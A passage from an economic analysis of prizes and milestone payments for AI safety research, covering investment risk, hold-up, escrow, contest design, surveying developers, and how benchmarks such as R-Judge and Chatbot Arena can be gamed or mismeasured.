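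Paying early also creates a risk that the firm will stop before finishing. Suppose the chance of buyers were only 20%. The firm would then need €30 million in total payments to take on the project. If it received all of this after a successful trial, it would do better to keep the money and stop, since finishing would cost €30 million and bring in only €20 million in expected sales. The government would have to hold back at least €10 million until the firm finished the project.

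Interim payments may also give the firm early evidence that the government keeps its word, since the firm is paid once before it commits the larger sum. But a small payment is weak evidence, because a government that readily pays €10 million in the first year might still find reasons not to pay €200 million in the fifth.

### When the firm doubts that it will be paid

In the original project, without the early trial, the firm might see only a 70% chance of receiving the €40 million if it succeeds. The promise would then be worth €28 million after a success, so the firm would turn it down. To make up for the doubt, the government would have to offer about €57 million (€40 million divided by 0.7).

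The general formula for the smallest prize that persuades the firm to invest is

*P* = (*C*/*p* − *qV*) / *t*

where *C* is the cost of the research, *p* the chance that it works, *q* the chance of finding buyers, *V* what they would spend, and *t* the chance that the government pays. *C*/*p* is the income the firm needs after a success (€80 million in the example) and *qV* is what it expects from customers (€40 million).

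If the government is certain to pay, the firm's distrust costs taxpayers an extra €8.6 million on average without producing more research. Raising the offer might backfire, because a very large promise is easier to break. DFID argues that a modest but credible policy is more likely to attract investment than a generous one that investors think won't last. For example, a promise of €45 million that the firm thinks is 90% likely to be kept is worth more to it than a promise of €80 million that it thinks is 45% likely to be kept.

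### The hold-up problem

Once a firm has done the research, it can't get back the money it spent, and a powerful buyer can take advantage of this when payment is due. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose that the monitor is certain to work and that a single buyer values it at €100 million. It costs €40 million to develop and nothing to copy, so both sides would gain from the project. But if they negotiate after the firm has spent its €40 million, the firm is better off accepting any price above zero than walking away. If the firm expects the buyer to push the price down to €30 million, it won't start the project, because it would lose €10 million.

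*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models a vaccine firm that invests first and then bargains with a donor buying on behalf of a poor country. The firm gets a share *β* of their combined gain from the sale. If the gain is *G* and the firm must invest *K*, it invests only when *βG* is at least *K*. A firm with half of the bargaining power therefore invests only when the gain is at least twice the investment. As *β* approaches zero, the firm invests nothing, however valuable the vaccine would be.

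The problem is most serious when there is one dominant buyer or when the public expects the product to be cheap. For example, Arnesen and Glennerster suggest that the inventor of heat-tolerant sorghum might face pressure to sell the seed at cost or give it away after a heat wave had ruined harvests. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that even the agreed price in the pneumococcal vaccine programme fell from $3.50 to $2.90 a dose after pressure from purchasers and the public.

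An AI developer with thousands of customers has less to fear from any one of them. But a safety method could put it in the sorghum inventor's position. After a serious accident, a company with a fix would probably face demands to share it, and a government could require every developer to use it without arranging for the company to be paid. The milestone payment also comes from a single payer, which can reinterpret the rules once the research is complete.

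### Contracts and escrow

The obvious remedy is a contract that fixes the payment before the firm invests and that the firm can enforce in court. The contract also has to set out how the work will be judged. Kremer and colleagues point out that a funder with too much freedom to interpret the product specification can hold up firms by applying it too strictly. For an AI safety milestone, the funder could demand another round of tests after a model had passed the ones in the contract.

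A funder can also put the money in escrow, handing it to a third-party administrator that may release it only on agreed terms. In the model, this works only if the funder cannot use the money for anything else. If it can, it treats each euro of subsidy as its own money and bargains the price down to compensate, so the original design for an advance market commitment does not increase investment. The administrator must also be unable to renegotiate privately with the funder, and Kremer and colleagues suggest that letting the firm sue would help prevent such renegotiation.

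Locking the money away can instead tempt the funder and the firm to collude. If the firm's product is useless but meets the letter of the specification, and the funder can't get its money back, both may gain by calling the product a success and sharing the fund. A government might, for instance, accept a weak safety result in return for cheap access to the winner's model. For vaccines, Kremer and colleagues would have the poor country contribute a small payment, so that it has a reason to refuse a useless product. A milestone scheme without customers would need an independent judge who gains nothing from either verdict.

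Even a locked fund may be worth less to the firm than its face value. In the basic model, the funder must still agree to each purchase, so it can bargain for part of the fund. A firm with half of the bargaining power gains only €20 million from a €40 million fund. A purchase guarantee, as Kremer and colleagues define it, lets the firm sell on the agreed terms without the funder's consent. A prize can do much the same if an independent judge's decision triggers payment automatically.

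Escrow is also expensive. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be* gives an example in which firms discount future income at 8% a year, while money in escrow earns 2%. At those rates, a payment worth €40 million to a firm today would have to be about €59 million if it arrived in five years, and the government would need to set aside about €53 million now. It might get all of this back if nobody succeeded, but it couldn't spend the money on anything else in the meantime.

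### Starting research and spreading the result

A payment that persuades a firm to start a project may have no effect on how widely the firm supplies the result. Kremer and colleagues show this with a fixed fund that pays a subsidy on each dose of vaccine. A single supplier can eventually collect the whole fund with a small factory, and a larger factory would only let it collect the money sooner. If the fund earns interest in escrow, the supplier gains nothing by collecting sooner, so the subsidy gives it no extra reason to build the larger factory. The fund can still make the research worthwhile if the vaccine doesn't exist yet, because only the fund's total matters for the decision to do the research.

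A prize for a safety technique has the same limitation, because the developer collects €40 million whether it then uses the technique in one product or in all of them. For vaccines, Kremer and colleagues find that a funder can do better by tying the money to the quantity supplied, and best of all by paying only if the firm supplies a specified amount. An AI programme could similarly pay half of the reward when a model passes the test and the rest in proportion to the share of the developer's users who get the safer model.

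### Would safety milestones work like scaling laws?

Rehse and Valet compare milestone payments with scaling laws, but the two reduce different risks for investors. Scaling laws reduced technical risk, while investors still had to guess how much revenue a better model would bring. A milestone payment sets the revenue from a safer model in advance, but investors don't know how much safety their money will buy.

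Whether safety improves predictably affects how much a series of milestones is worth to a firm. Suppose there are two milestones, each costing €20 million to attempt and paying €40 million, and a firm has a 50% chance of reaching the first. By itself, the first milestone only breaks even on average. If safety improves predictably, reaching it might raise the chance of reaching the second to 90%, which would give the second attempt an expected profit of €16 million. Since the firm has a 50% chance of getting that far, the series is worth €8 million to it at the start, so an investor has good reason to fund the first attempt.

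If progress is unpredictable, the firm's chance of reaching the second milestone is still 50% after it reaches the first. The second attempt also just breaks even, so the two milestones together are worth no more to the firm than two separate bets. The second attempt is worth less if the firm reached the first milestone by using up the easy improvements. If that cut its chance of reaching the second to 25%, the firm would take its €40 million and stop unless the second payment were at least €80 million.

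Rehse and Valet give reasons to expect the less convenient cases. They call for breakthroughs because they think current methods, such as curating training data or adding guardrails, can't fully make up for the faults of the underlying technology. A breakthrough might open a predictable path, but investors can't rely on that path until someone makes the breakthrough. Newer models don't always improve either, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. One model is little evidence about the trend, and it doesn't show what more spending on safety would have achieved.

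Rehse and Valet want the payments to reward finding a predictable path as well as following one. A funder could make this an explicit goal, for example by offering a prize to a developer that used small models to forecast how much safer a larger one would be, then trained the larger model and got the forecast improvement. That would give later investors the information they lack.

Even if progress is erratic, a ladder can help investors by letting them stop after an early failure, providing cash along the way and bringing some of the income forward. Earlier income can be important for long projects. At a discount rate of 8%, a promise of €40 million in ten years is worth only about €18.5 million today. For this reason, DFID doubts that advance market commitments do much to encourage innovations that are far from market, and considers them better suited to incremental research and to spreading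 existing technologies. Kremer and colleagues are more optimistic about distant products, provided that the fund is large enough to cover the research. On either view, a government has to offer a good deal more for a safety breakthrough than for a predictable improvement, because firms must accept both a longer wait and a greater chance of failure.

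## How large should each payment be, and who should receive it?

A payment should be large enough to get serious developers to compete, but no larger than the milestone's value to the public. If they would only compete for more than the milestone is worth, the government shouldn't offer a payment.

The upper limit is hard to calculate. The project in the earlier example, which cuts the chance of a €1 billion accident from 3% to 1%, is worth €20 million if nobody would otherwise have done it. If a developer would have done the same work two years later, and the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the project is worth only about €4 million. If it cut the chance only to 2.8%, it would be worth €2 million, even if nobody would otherwise have done it. Nobody can estimate such small changes in risk reliably, so the upper limit can rule out an extravagant payment but is rarely precise enough to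 set the amount.

Rehse, Valet and Walter therefore want a reward just large enough to motivate developers, but they would set it on the high side if in doubt. The monitor project from the investment example shows why. The firm needs a prize of €40 million to take on research with a 50% chance of success. Suppose success would be worth €200 million to the public. If the prize were €35 million, the firm would decline and the public would lose €80 million on average (half of €200 million, minus the €20 million it would have paid). A prize of €60 million would overpay the firm by only €10 million on average. The case for a high offer is much weaker if success is worth €50 million, because the low offer then loses the public only €5 million on average.

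### Asking developers what they need

Developers know more than officials about what they need, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues propose surveying them with a method called choice-matching. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) presents the method, which is designed for multiple-choice questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent also does a second task with real consequences, and their payoff depends partly on their own performance in it and partly on the performance of people who gave the same answer to the question.

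In one example, a company asks people to rate a trial product from 1 to 5 and to pick their favourite from a list of existing products. Each person then receives either their own pick or the pick of someone who gave the same rating. A person who disliked the trial product but politely gave it a 5 might receive something that only people who liked the trial product enjoy. Rating honestly gives each person the best chance of receiving a product they like.

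The method works if people who share an honest answer want roughly the same thing in the second task, and those whose honest answers differ want different things. At least one other respondent must also have chosen each possible answer. Otherwise, the respondent gets nothing or only a fixed fee.

In ZEW's version, the government asks developers for the smallest reward they would need and the most they would pay for graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. It then offers each developer processors at the price named by another developer with a similar minimum reward, and ideally requires the developer to buy them. Rehse and colleagues expect developers that need larger rewards to plan to use more computing, and so to value processors more. A developer that exaggerated its minimum would therefore have to pay the higher price named by a developer that needs a larger reward.

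Suppose five developers honestly state minimums of €20 million, €35 million, €50 million, €80 million and €120 million, and the government wants three entrants. It sets the reward at €50 million, which is enough for the first three.

### Why a developer might still exaggerate

The developer that needs €50 million can raise the reward by claiming to need €80 million, because the third-lowest answer then becomes €80 million. If it has a 30% chance of winning, the extra €30 million is worth €9 million to it. Claiming €79 million would be slightly better, since that would keep the fourth developer out. The two developers with lower minimums could raise the reward in the same way. Rehse and colleagues warn that developers might collude to push rewards up, but here any one of the three could do it alone.

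A developer that lies is penalized by having to buy processors for more than they are worth to it. Suppose it values a batch at €20 million and the developer it imitates values the same batch at €22 million. Lying then costs it €2 million but gains it €9 million. With valuations 10% apart, the government would have to make it buy a batch worth €90 million to cancel the gain, but the reward for telling the truth is only €50 million.

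The original theorem doesn't cover this situation, in which developers hope to win the reward that their answers determine. In the general model of Cvitanić and colleagues, a respondent's answer affects their payoff only through the matching.

ZEW's version also gives developers a reason to understate how much they need, because a low answer leads to a low price for processors. Rehse and colleagues say that exaggeration leads to an unattractively high price and that the opposite holds for understatement, but any buyer would welcome a low price. A developer that needed €120 million and did not intend to compete could say €20 million to get cheap processors. The third-lowest answer would then fall to €35 million, and only two developers would enter.

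The government could correct the pricing by drawing a price at random and making each developer buy whenever that price is below a stated valuation. The valuation would sometimes be the developer's own and sometimes that of another developer with a similar minimum. A developer matched with too high a valuation would then make some purchases at a loss, and one matched with too low a valuation would miss some bargains. This would restore the logic of the original method, but developers would still have a stake in the reward.

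There may also be too few developers. Cvitanić and colleagues' method needs at least two more respondents than possible answers, so five developers could choose among at most three ranges. Suppose the ranges are below €40 million, €40–70 million and above €70 million. The developer that needs €50 million is alone in the middle range, so the matching gives it no reward for honesty, even though its answer determines the payment. Changing the ranges wouldn't solve the problem, because having at least two developers in each of three ranges would take six developers.

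Rehse and colleagues reply that imprecise information is better than none. This is reasonable if the errors are random, but the likely winners all want a higher figure. Choice-matching would work better for surveying engineers and investors who won't compete for the prize, though they would know less about each developer's costs.

### Auctions, estimates and rising rewards

In an auction, a developer that asks for too much can lose its place. The government could admit the three lowest bidders and set the reward at the lowest rejected bid, which is €80 million in the example. No admitted developer could raise the reward by exaggerating, because a rejected developer's bid would set it. The auction would cost the government €30 million more than a survey that everyone answered truthfully, but no more than a survey in which one developer said €80 million.

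However, the auction would exclude outsiders, including an unknown team with a better idea. It might also attract firms with no real prospects, since a winning bidder that fails owes nothing. The government would need to screen bidders or ask for deposits. McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with Entry*, found that an ordinary sealed-bid auction attracts the best number of bidders when entering is costly. But their model assumes the seller already has something to sell, and a research contest may produce nothing.

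Officials could instead estimate the costs themselves. Records of wages and computing bills would help, but the necessary prize also depends heavily on the chance of success, which nobody can audit. In the monitor example, lowering that chance from 50% to 40% raises the necessary prize from €40 million to €60 million. If the chance stays at 50%, a 10% increase in cost raises the prize only to €48 million.

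A government that didn't trust surveys or estimates could start with a low reward and raise it until enough developers entered. If it offered €10 million in the first year and added €10 million a year, it would have its three entrants in the fifth year, at €50 million, which is a long wait in AI. A developer might also secretly finish the work and hold it back while the reward grew, unless it feared that a rival would claim the money first. The government could discourage this by freezing the reward as soon as three developers had registered and paid a deposit.

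### How rivals dilute a reward

The more entrants a funder wants, the higher the reward must be to attract the last of them. Each additional entrant also makes the reward less valuable to the others.

In the monitor example, a firm with no rivals has a 50% chance of winning €40 million, so its expected payout is the €20 million it needs. If three identical firms enter and only one can win, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Each firm's chance of winning is a third of that, about 0.29, so the prize must rise to about €69 million (€20 million divided by 0.29) to give each firm the same expected payout.

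This calculation assumes that:

- each firm spends its €40 million before it learns how the others have done;
- their chances of success are independent, and each successful firm is equally likely to finish first;
- firms care only about their average profit and are certain that the government will pay;
- a firm that succeeds but finishes late can still expect €40 million in sales.

If only the winner found customers, the prize would have to be about €97 million. If all three firms relied on the same idea and would succeed or fail together, each would have a one-in-six chance of winning. The prize would have to be €120 million, and the two extra firms wouldn't make success any more likely.

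If the firms' chances of success are independent, each firm adds €20 million to the government's average cost. The second firm raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 75%, which justifies its cost if the milestone is worth more than €80 million. The third raises that chance to 87.5%, which justifies its cost only if the milestone is worth more than €160 million.

Dilution also complicates ZEW's survey, in which each developer states the reward it would need to reach the milestone first. Each developer's answer depends on how many rivals it expects, and that number depends on the reward the survey is supposed to set. The government could avoid this problem by asking each developer for the minimum reward it would need at each possible number of entrants.

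### Paying the first, the best or everyone

Rehse and colleagues would pay the first developer to pass. The government could also pay the developer with the best result by a deadline, divide a fixed sum among all who pass, or pay each of them the full amount. The table applies these rules to the three identical firms.

| Who gets paid | Sum the government must offer | Most it could pay | Average cost |
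|---|---|---|---|
| First to pass | €69m | €69m | €60m |
| Best by a deadline, if it passes | €69m | €69m | €60m |
| All who pass, sharing one sum | €69m | €69m | €60m |
| All who pass, each in full | €40m each | €120m | €60m |

Paying the first firm to pass costs the same on average as paying the best firm at the deadline, because each firm must expect €20 million under either rule. Paying the first rewards speed and lets the others stop spending if they hear about the winner in time, but it gives nobody a reason to do better than the pass mark. Paying the best rewards further improvement, but the government has to wait until the deadline even if someone succeeds early.

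Paying everyone in full removes the dilution, but the government must have €120 million available. Full payment makes most sense when developers keep their methods secret, because a second developer's users then get a safe model only if that developer also succeeds. If the winner has to publish a method that others can use, one success may be enough, and paying only the first is easier to defend. Publication is optional in ZEW's programme, so it could pay one company without making other companies' customers any safer.

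### Should the government limit entry or split the prize?

Economists have studied the number of contestants mainly in contests for the best result by a deadline. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, found that a sponsor should limit entry, because each researcher puts in less effort when there are more contestants. His model covers cases where a court can't verify the quality of the research, so the sponsor promises to pay someone and picks the best entry. A milestone with a clear pass mark is a different kind of contest, though researchers in both fear losing when there are many contestants.

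Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, find that two competitors are best in a large class of contests. When all firms have the same costs, the sponsor charges entry fees that recover their expected profits, so it ends up paying for the research plus each firm's fixed cost of taking part. A third firm adds a fixed cost without making the research cheaper, while a single firm could win without doing any work. The paper's technical appendix proves that the result also holds when costs differ, provided that the ratio of the highest cost among entrants to their average cost never falls as the sponsor admits more firms.

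In that model, the quality of the best result depends only on the total amount of research, not on how many teams do it. The model leaves out a major reason to use prizes, which is that nobody knows which approach will work and different teams may try different ones. The case for only two entrants is therefore strong when everyone would use similar methods, such as training on more safety data, and weak when the milestone needs a new idea.

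In theory, the best way to split the money also depends on the circumstances. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, study contests in which each contestant knows only their own ability and the sponsor wants as much effort as possible. A single prize is best if each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last. Several prizes may be better if each extra unit is harder than the last, as it might be for a developer that had already hired the few available experts. Olszewski and Siegel (2017), in *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, find that when contestants dislike risk, many prizes that gradually decline in value are typically best. Their result is for contests with many entrants, so it applies better to open competitions among academics than to a race among a few large companies.

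### When hiding progress keeps firms working

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a case these results don't cover, in which firms don't know whether an innovation is feasible and become more pessimistic as attempts fail. If the sponsor announces each success as soon as it happens, it should give the whole prize to the first winner. But it can sometimes do better by saying nothing until the deadline and dividing the prize equally among everyone who succeeded.

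Suppose there is a 40% chance that a safety goal is achievable. If it is, each attempt has a 50% chance of working. Two firms can make up to two attempts each, at €7.5 million per attempt, for a prize of €100 million.

In a public race for the whole prize, both firms try once. If both fail, each learns of the other's failure, and the chance that the goal is achievable drops to one in seven. Even with no rival, another attempt would be worth only about €7.1 million (half of one-seventh of €100 million), so both give up.

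If the sponsor hides the results and splits the prize, a firm that fails knows only about its own failure and still puts the chance that the goal is achievable at 25%. If it is achievable, the firm's rival has a 75% chance of succeeding in two attempts and taking half the prize, so success is worth €62.5 million to the firm on average. Another attempt is worth about €7.8 million, and the firm tries again. The overall chance that someone succeeds rises from 30% to 37.5%.

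Both changes are necessary. If the sponsor hid the results but still gave the whole prize to the first firm to succeed, a firm would worry that its rival had already won. If it split the prize but announced the results, the firms would still give up after two failures. With two firms, the hidden contest is better if half of the prize would be enough to keep a firm trying even after its rival had succeeded. Halac and colleagues assume that the firms are identical, that the sponsor values only one success, and that one firm's failure is bad news for the other. If the firms used unrelated approaches, or already knew that the goal was achievable, the public race would be best.

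A series of milestone payments makes secrecy difficult, because rivals can infer from each payment that someone has passed a milestone. In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2024) model a race to two breakthroughs in which one firm has already made the first. They find that the firm behind never gives up earlier when the sponsor conceals its first breakthrough. A government could keep progress secret by delaying all payments until the end, but small firms would then go without cash they might need to finish.

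### Partial and failed results

Secrecy has a drawback that the model of Halac and colleagues leaves out. In their model, a failure shows only that the goal may be impossible, but in real research it often also shows which method to avoid, so a rival that hears about it can try something else.

Delaney warns that prizes discourage researchers from sharing early results, failed directions and useful tools, so teams waste effort repeating one another's work. Suppose one of the three firms in the dilution example could publish a failed experiment that would raise each rival's chance of success from 50% to 60%. Publishing would raise the chance that somebody develops the monitor from 87.5% to 92%. But it would also cut the firm's own chance of winning the €69 million prize from about 29% to 26%, lowering its expected winnings by about €2 million, so the firm would keep the experiment to itself.

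The government could pay the firm slightly more than €2 million to publish. Delaney similarly suggests intermediate prizes for promising failures and for partial results, provided the winners share those results. Judges would have to decide which failures were informative, since a firm could otherwise collect money for experiments it never expected to work.

The main payment rule also affects how much firms share. If everyone who passes receives the full €40 million, a rival's success does not reduce a firm's own reward, so the firm risks only lost sales by publishing. A race for a single prize leads the same firm to keep its research secret, even if it would otherwise have published. Academic teams have more to lose from this secrecy than companies that already keep their research private.

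Some safety results are dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of a failed defence against misuse could help an attacker. The government could pay for such results on condition that firms share them confidentially with the other contestants, though confidentiality would be hard to enforce in an open contest where anyone can register.

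## What can be measured well enough to pay for?

A milestone scheme needs a test that distinguishes success from failure. Rehse and Valet propose measuring both safety and usefulness. To measure safety, testers would try to make each model misbehave, and validators would check whether they had succeeded. To measure usefulness, the EU could use public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Rehse and Valet call the Arena "difficult to game".

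Without a performance floor, a model could win by never answering. Some existing safety tests have a similar weakness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark (standard test) in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

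A one-line program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69 on R-Judge because of the benchmark's scoring formula. The formula, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share *π* of the records are unsafe, the program scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*), and in R-Judge *π* is 52.7%. A milestone set at 0.69 would therefore have paid for this program. If the benchmark instead averaged a model's accuracy on safe records and on unsafe ones, the program would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

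Weak models can also look safe. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the same study, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries to help a criminal and fails is scored as safer than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 models on this measure, but it also labelled 96% of the harmless R-Judge records unsafe.

A performance floor would exclude such a model only if it covered the same subjects as the safety test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions, though newer work also asks whether the refusal is helpful. If the safety test asked about dangerous chemistry and the floor tested only essay writing, a developer could pass both with a model that refused all chemistry questions. To exclude that model, the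 floor would need harmless chemistry questions that closely resemble the harmful ones.

### Goodhart's law and Chatbot Arena

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. A score can be good evidence about models that nobody built to maximise it. Once money depends on the score, developers look for the easiest way to raise it, which may leave the real problem untouched. Rehse and Valet give the example of a test that checks for forbidden keywords. A developer could train its model to avoid those words, and the model could still produce the same dangerous content.

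Four months after ZEW recommended Chatbot Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that its rankings were already distorted. The paper analysed 2 million head-to-head comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers, and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

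Each score depends partly on luck, so the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good the model is. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between those scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Developers can also train for the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

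LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test models privately and that its policy on this had been public since March 2024. By its analysis, a developer that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would shrink as new votes came in. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

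Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its models in the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own site. LMArena has the better argument on the size of the private-testing advantage. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena objects that the result depends on how much variation they assumed. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, while an 11-point lead means winning only about 52%.

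But overlapping margins of error are a problem for a prize. If the performance floor were 1060, the same model would have passed under one name and failed under the other. The EU could reduce this risk by collecting more votes. It could also remove the advantage of private testing by making developers name their final model before voting starts and counting only the votes cast after that. Neither change would stop developers from training for the Arena.

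The Arena also ranks models against each other, so a floor that required a place in the top ten would become harder to meet each time a rival released a better model. The EU could avoid this by requiring a minimum share of votes against one fixed model instead. Voters may also penalize a model for refusing a dangerous request, even though the safety test would reward the refusal.

### Safety scores that follow capability

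A government can also waste money by paying for a genuine improvement in a score that developers would have made anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for safety benchmarks with this problem. They combined the results of 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

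| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers people prefer | 0.62 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
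| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks followed capability closely. Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA behaved much like another capability test. This is awkward for Rehse and Valet, who cite the paper as evidence that safety is difficult to measure but still use factual correctness as their leading example. (The Arena's correlation matters less to them, because they use it to measure usefulness.)

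A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A hospital is safer with a model that makes fewer factual errors, however the developer achieved it. But if today's best model gets 5% of facts wrong and the next one will get 3% wrong simply because it is larger, a prize for reaching 3% would pay for an improvement that would have happened anyway. The government could instead pay for a lower error rate than a model's capability predicts. Developers might then make their models look less capable to beat the prediction, so this rule would also need a performance floor.

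Scores with negative correlations, by contrast, get worse as models get larger unless there is further safety work, because larger models know more about weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly observes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 can't design a weapon at all. A prize for improving one of these scores is more likely to pay for extra work, provided that a minimum capability requirement excludes models as weak as GPT-2.

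Sometimes the correlation depends on a small choice in the formula. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. Across language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that improves as the model becomes more accurate.

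RMS calibration error is easy to game, although it looks like a better basis for a prize than the Brier score. A model that gets 60% of questions right could achieve a perfect score by assigning 60% confidence to every answer, which would not help users tell which answers to trust. The Brier score penalises this strategy through the same term that ties the score to accuracy.

### What later studies found

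The models that Ren and colleagues tested are now old, but later studies have supported a narrower version of their claim. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve partly independently of each other. Wang and colleagues found that the connection depends on which safety score is used. Models that did well on a general knowledge test also had better average accuracy on R-Judge (a correlation of 0.71), but they were hardly better at recognising harmless records (0.16).

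In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model.

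A government offering money for "less bias" would therefore have to name a particular test, and a model that won on that test might do badly on another test of bias. Such disagreement can be legitimate, since each test may cover a different part of a broad idea. Wang and colleagues make this point about agent safety, where three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders.

Their study also shows that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm safety and recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so their individual figures may also be imprecise.

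### How many trials does a milestone need?

Even a perfect benchmark gives uncertain results, because testers see only a sample of what a model does. For the earlier milestone of at most 1 wrong fact in 100, suppose testers ask 299 randomly chosen questions and the EU pays only if the model answers all of them correctly. A model with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Zero failures in 299 independent trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

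The table shows how often different models would pass, assuming new questions each time.

| True error rate | One attempt | Three attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 99% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.7% | 21% |

A developer whose model is twice as good as the milestone requires would fail the single test 78% of the time. A strict test returns risk to the firm, which will want a larger prize to compensate. In the monitor example, the firm needed a €40 million prize if success guaranteed payment. With only a 22% chance of passing, it would need about €179 million. To have a 90% chance of passing on the first attempt, a developer would have to cut its error rate to about 0.035%, far below the EU's limit.

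Repeated attempts create the opposite risk, that a model that falls short of the milestone passes by luck. A model that makes twice as many errors as the milestone allows has almost no chance of passing a single test, but about a 21% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. With 27 attempts, the number of versions Meta tested on the Arena, the chance is about 6%.

A larger test would help both honest developers and the public. Suppose testers asked 2,000 questions and allowed up to 12 errors. A model with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 79% of the time, while a model at the 1% limit would pass only 4% of the time. A model with a 2% error rate would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of passing even once in 100 attempts. The drawback is that the larger test needs almost seven times as many questions.

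Showing that a model very rarely fails can be too expensive because it takes so many trials. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so the EU would need about 3 million clean trials to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. It could afford that many multiple-choice questions marked by computer, but hardly that many long tasks that an expert has to read.

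These calculations also assume that testers choose questions at random from the situations in which people will use the model, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. A model might refuse 99.9% of dangerous requests and still fail to protect against misuse if attackers can find and share a phrasing that works.

Rehse, Valet and Walter accept in an earlier brief, *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, that testers can never completely rule out unwanted behaviour. They suggest measuring how hard the behaviour is to produce, for example by how much money or skill testers need. A milestone might then require a model to withstand teams that each have €100,000 and a month to break it. The sample size would be the number of teams, however many prompts each one tried. If ten teams all failed, this would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26%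 of similar teams would succeed.

The budget would also be hard to choose. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed published cases of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and found none with complete cost figures. In every case, though, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed.

### When the scoring rule decides the winner

A model's score on a capability test can depend heavily on the software used to run it. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A prize for reaching 90% would have paid out only if its rules allowed the second set-up.

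The standard software makes it easier to compare models, while the other set-up may be closer to what customers use. Safety tests involve the same choice, because a developer can add filters that block a model's dangerous answers. The EU should probably test a model with its filters if it wants to protect the public from a particular service, but it should test without them if the winner has to publish the model, since anyone could then remove them.

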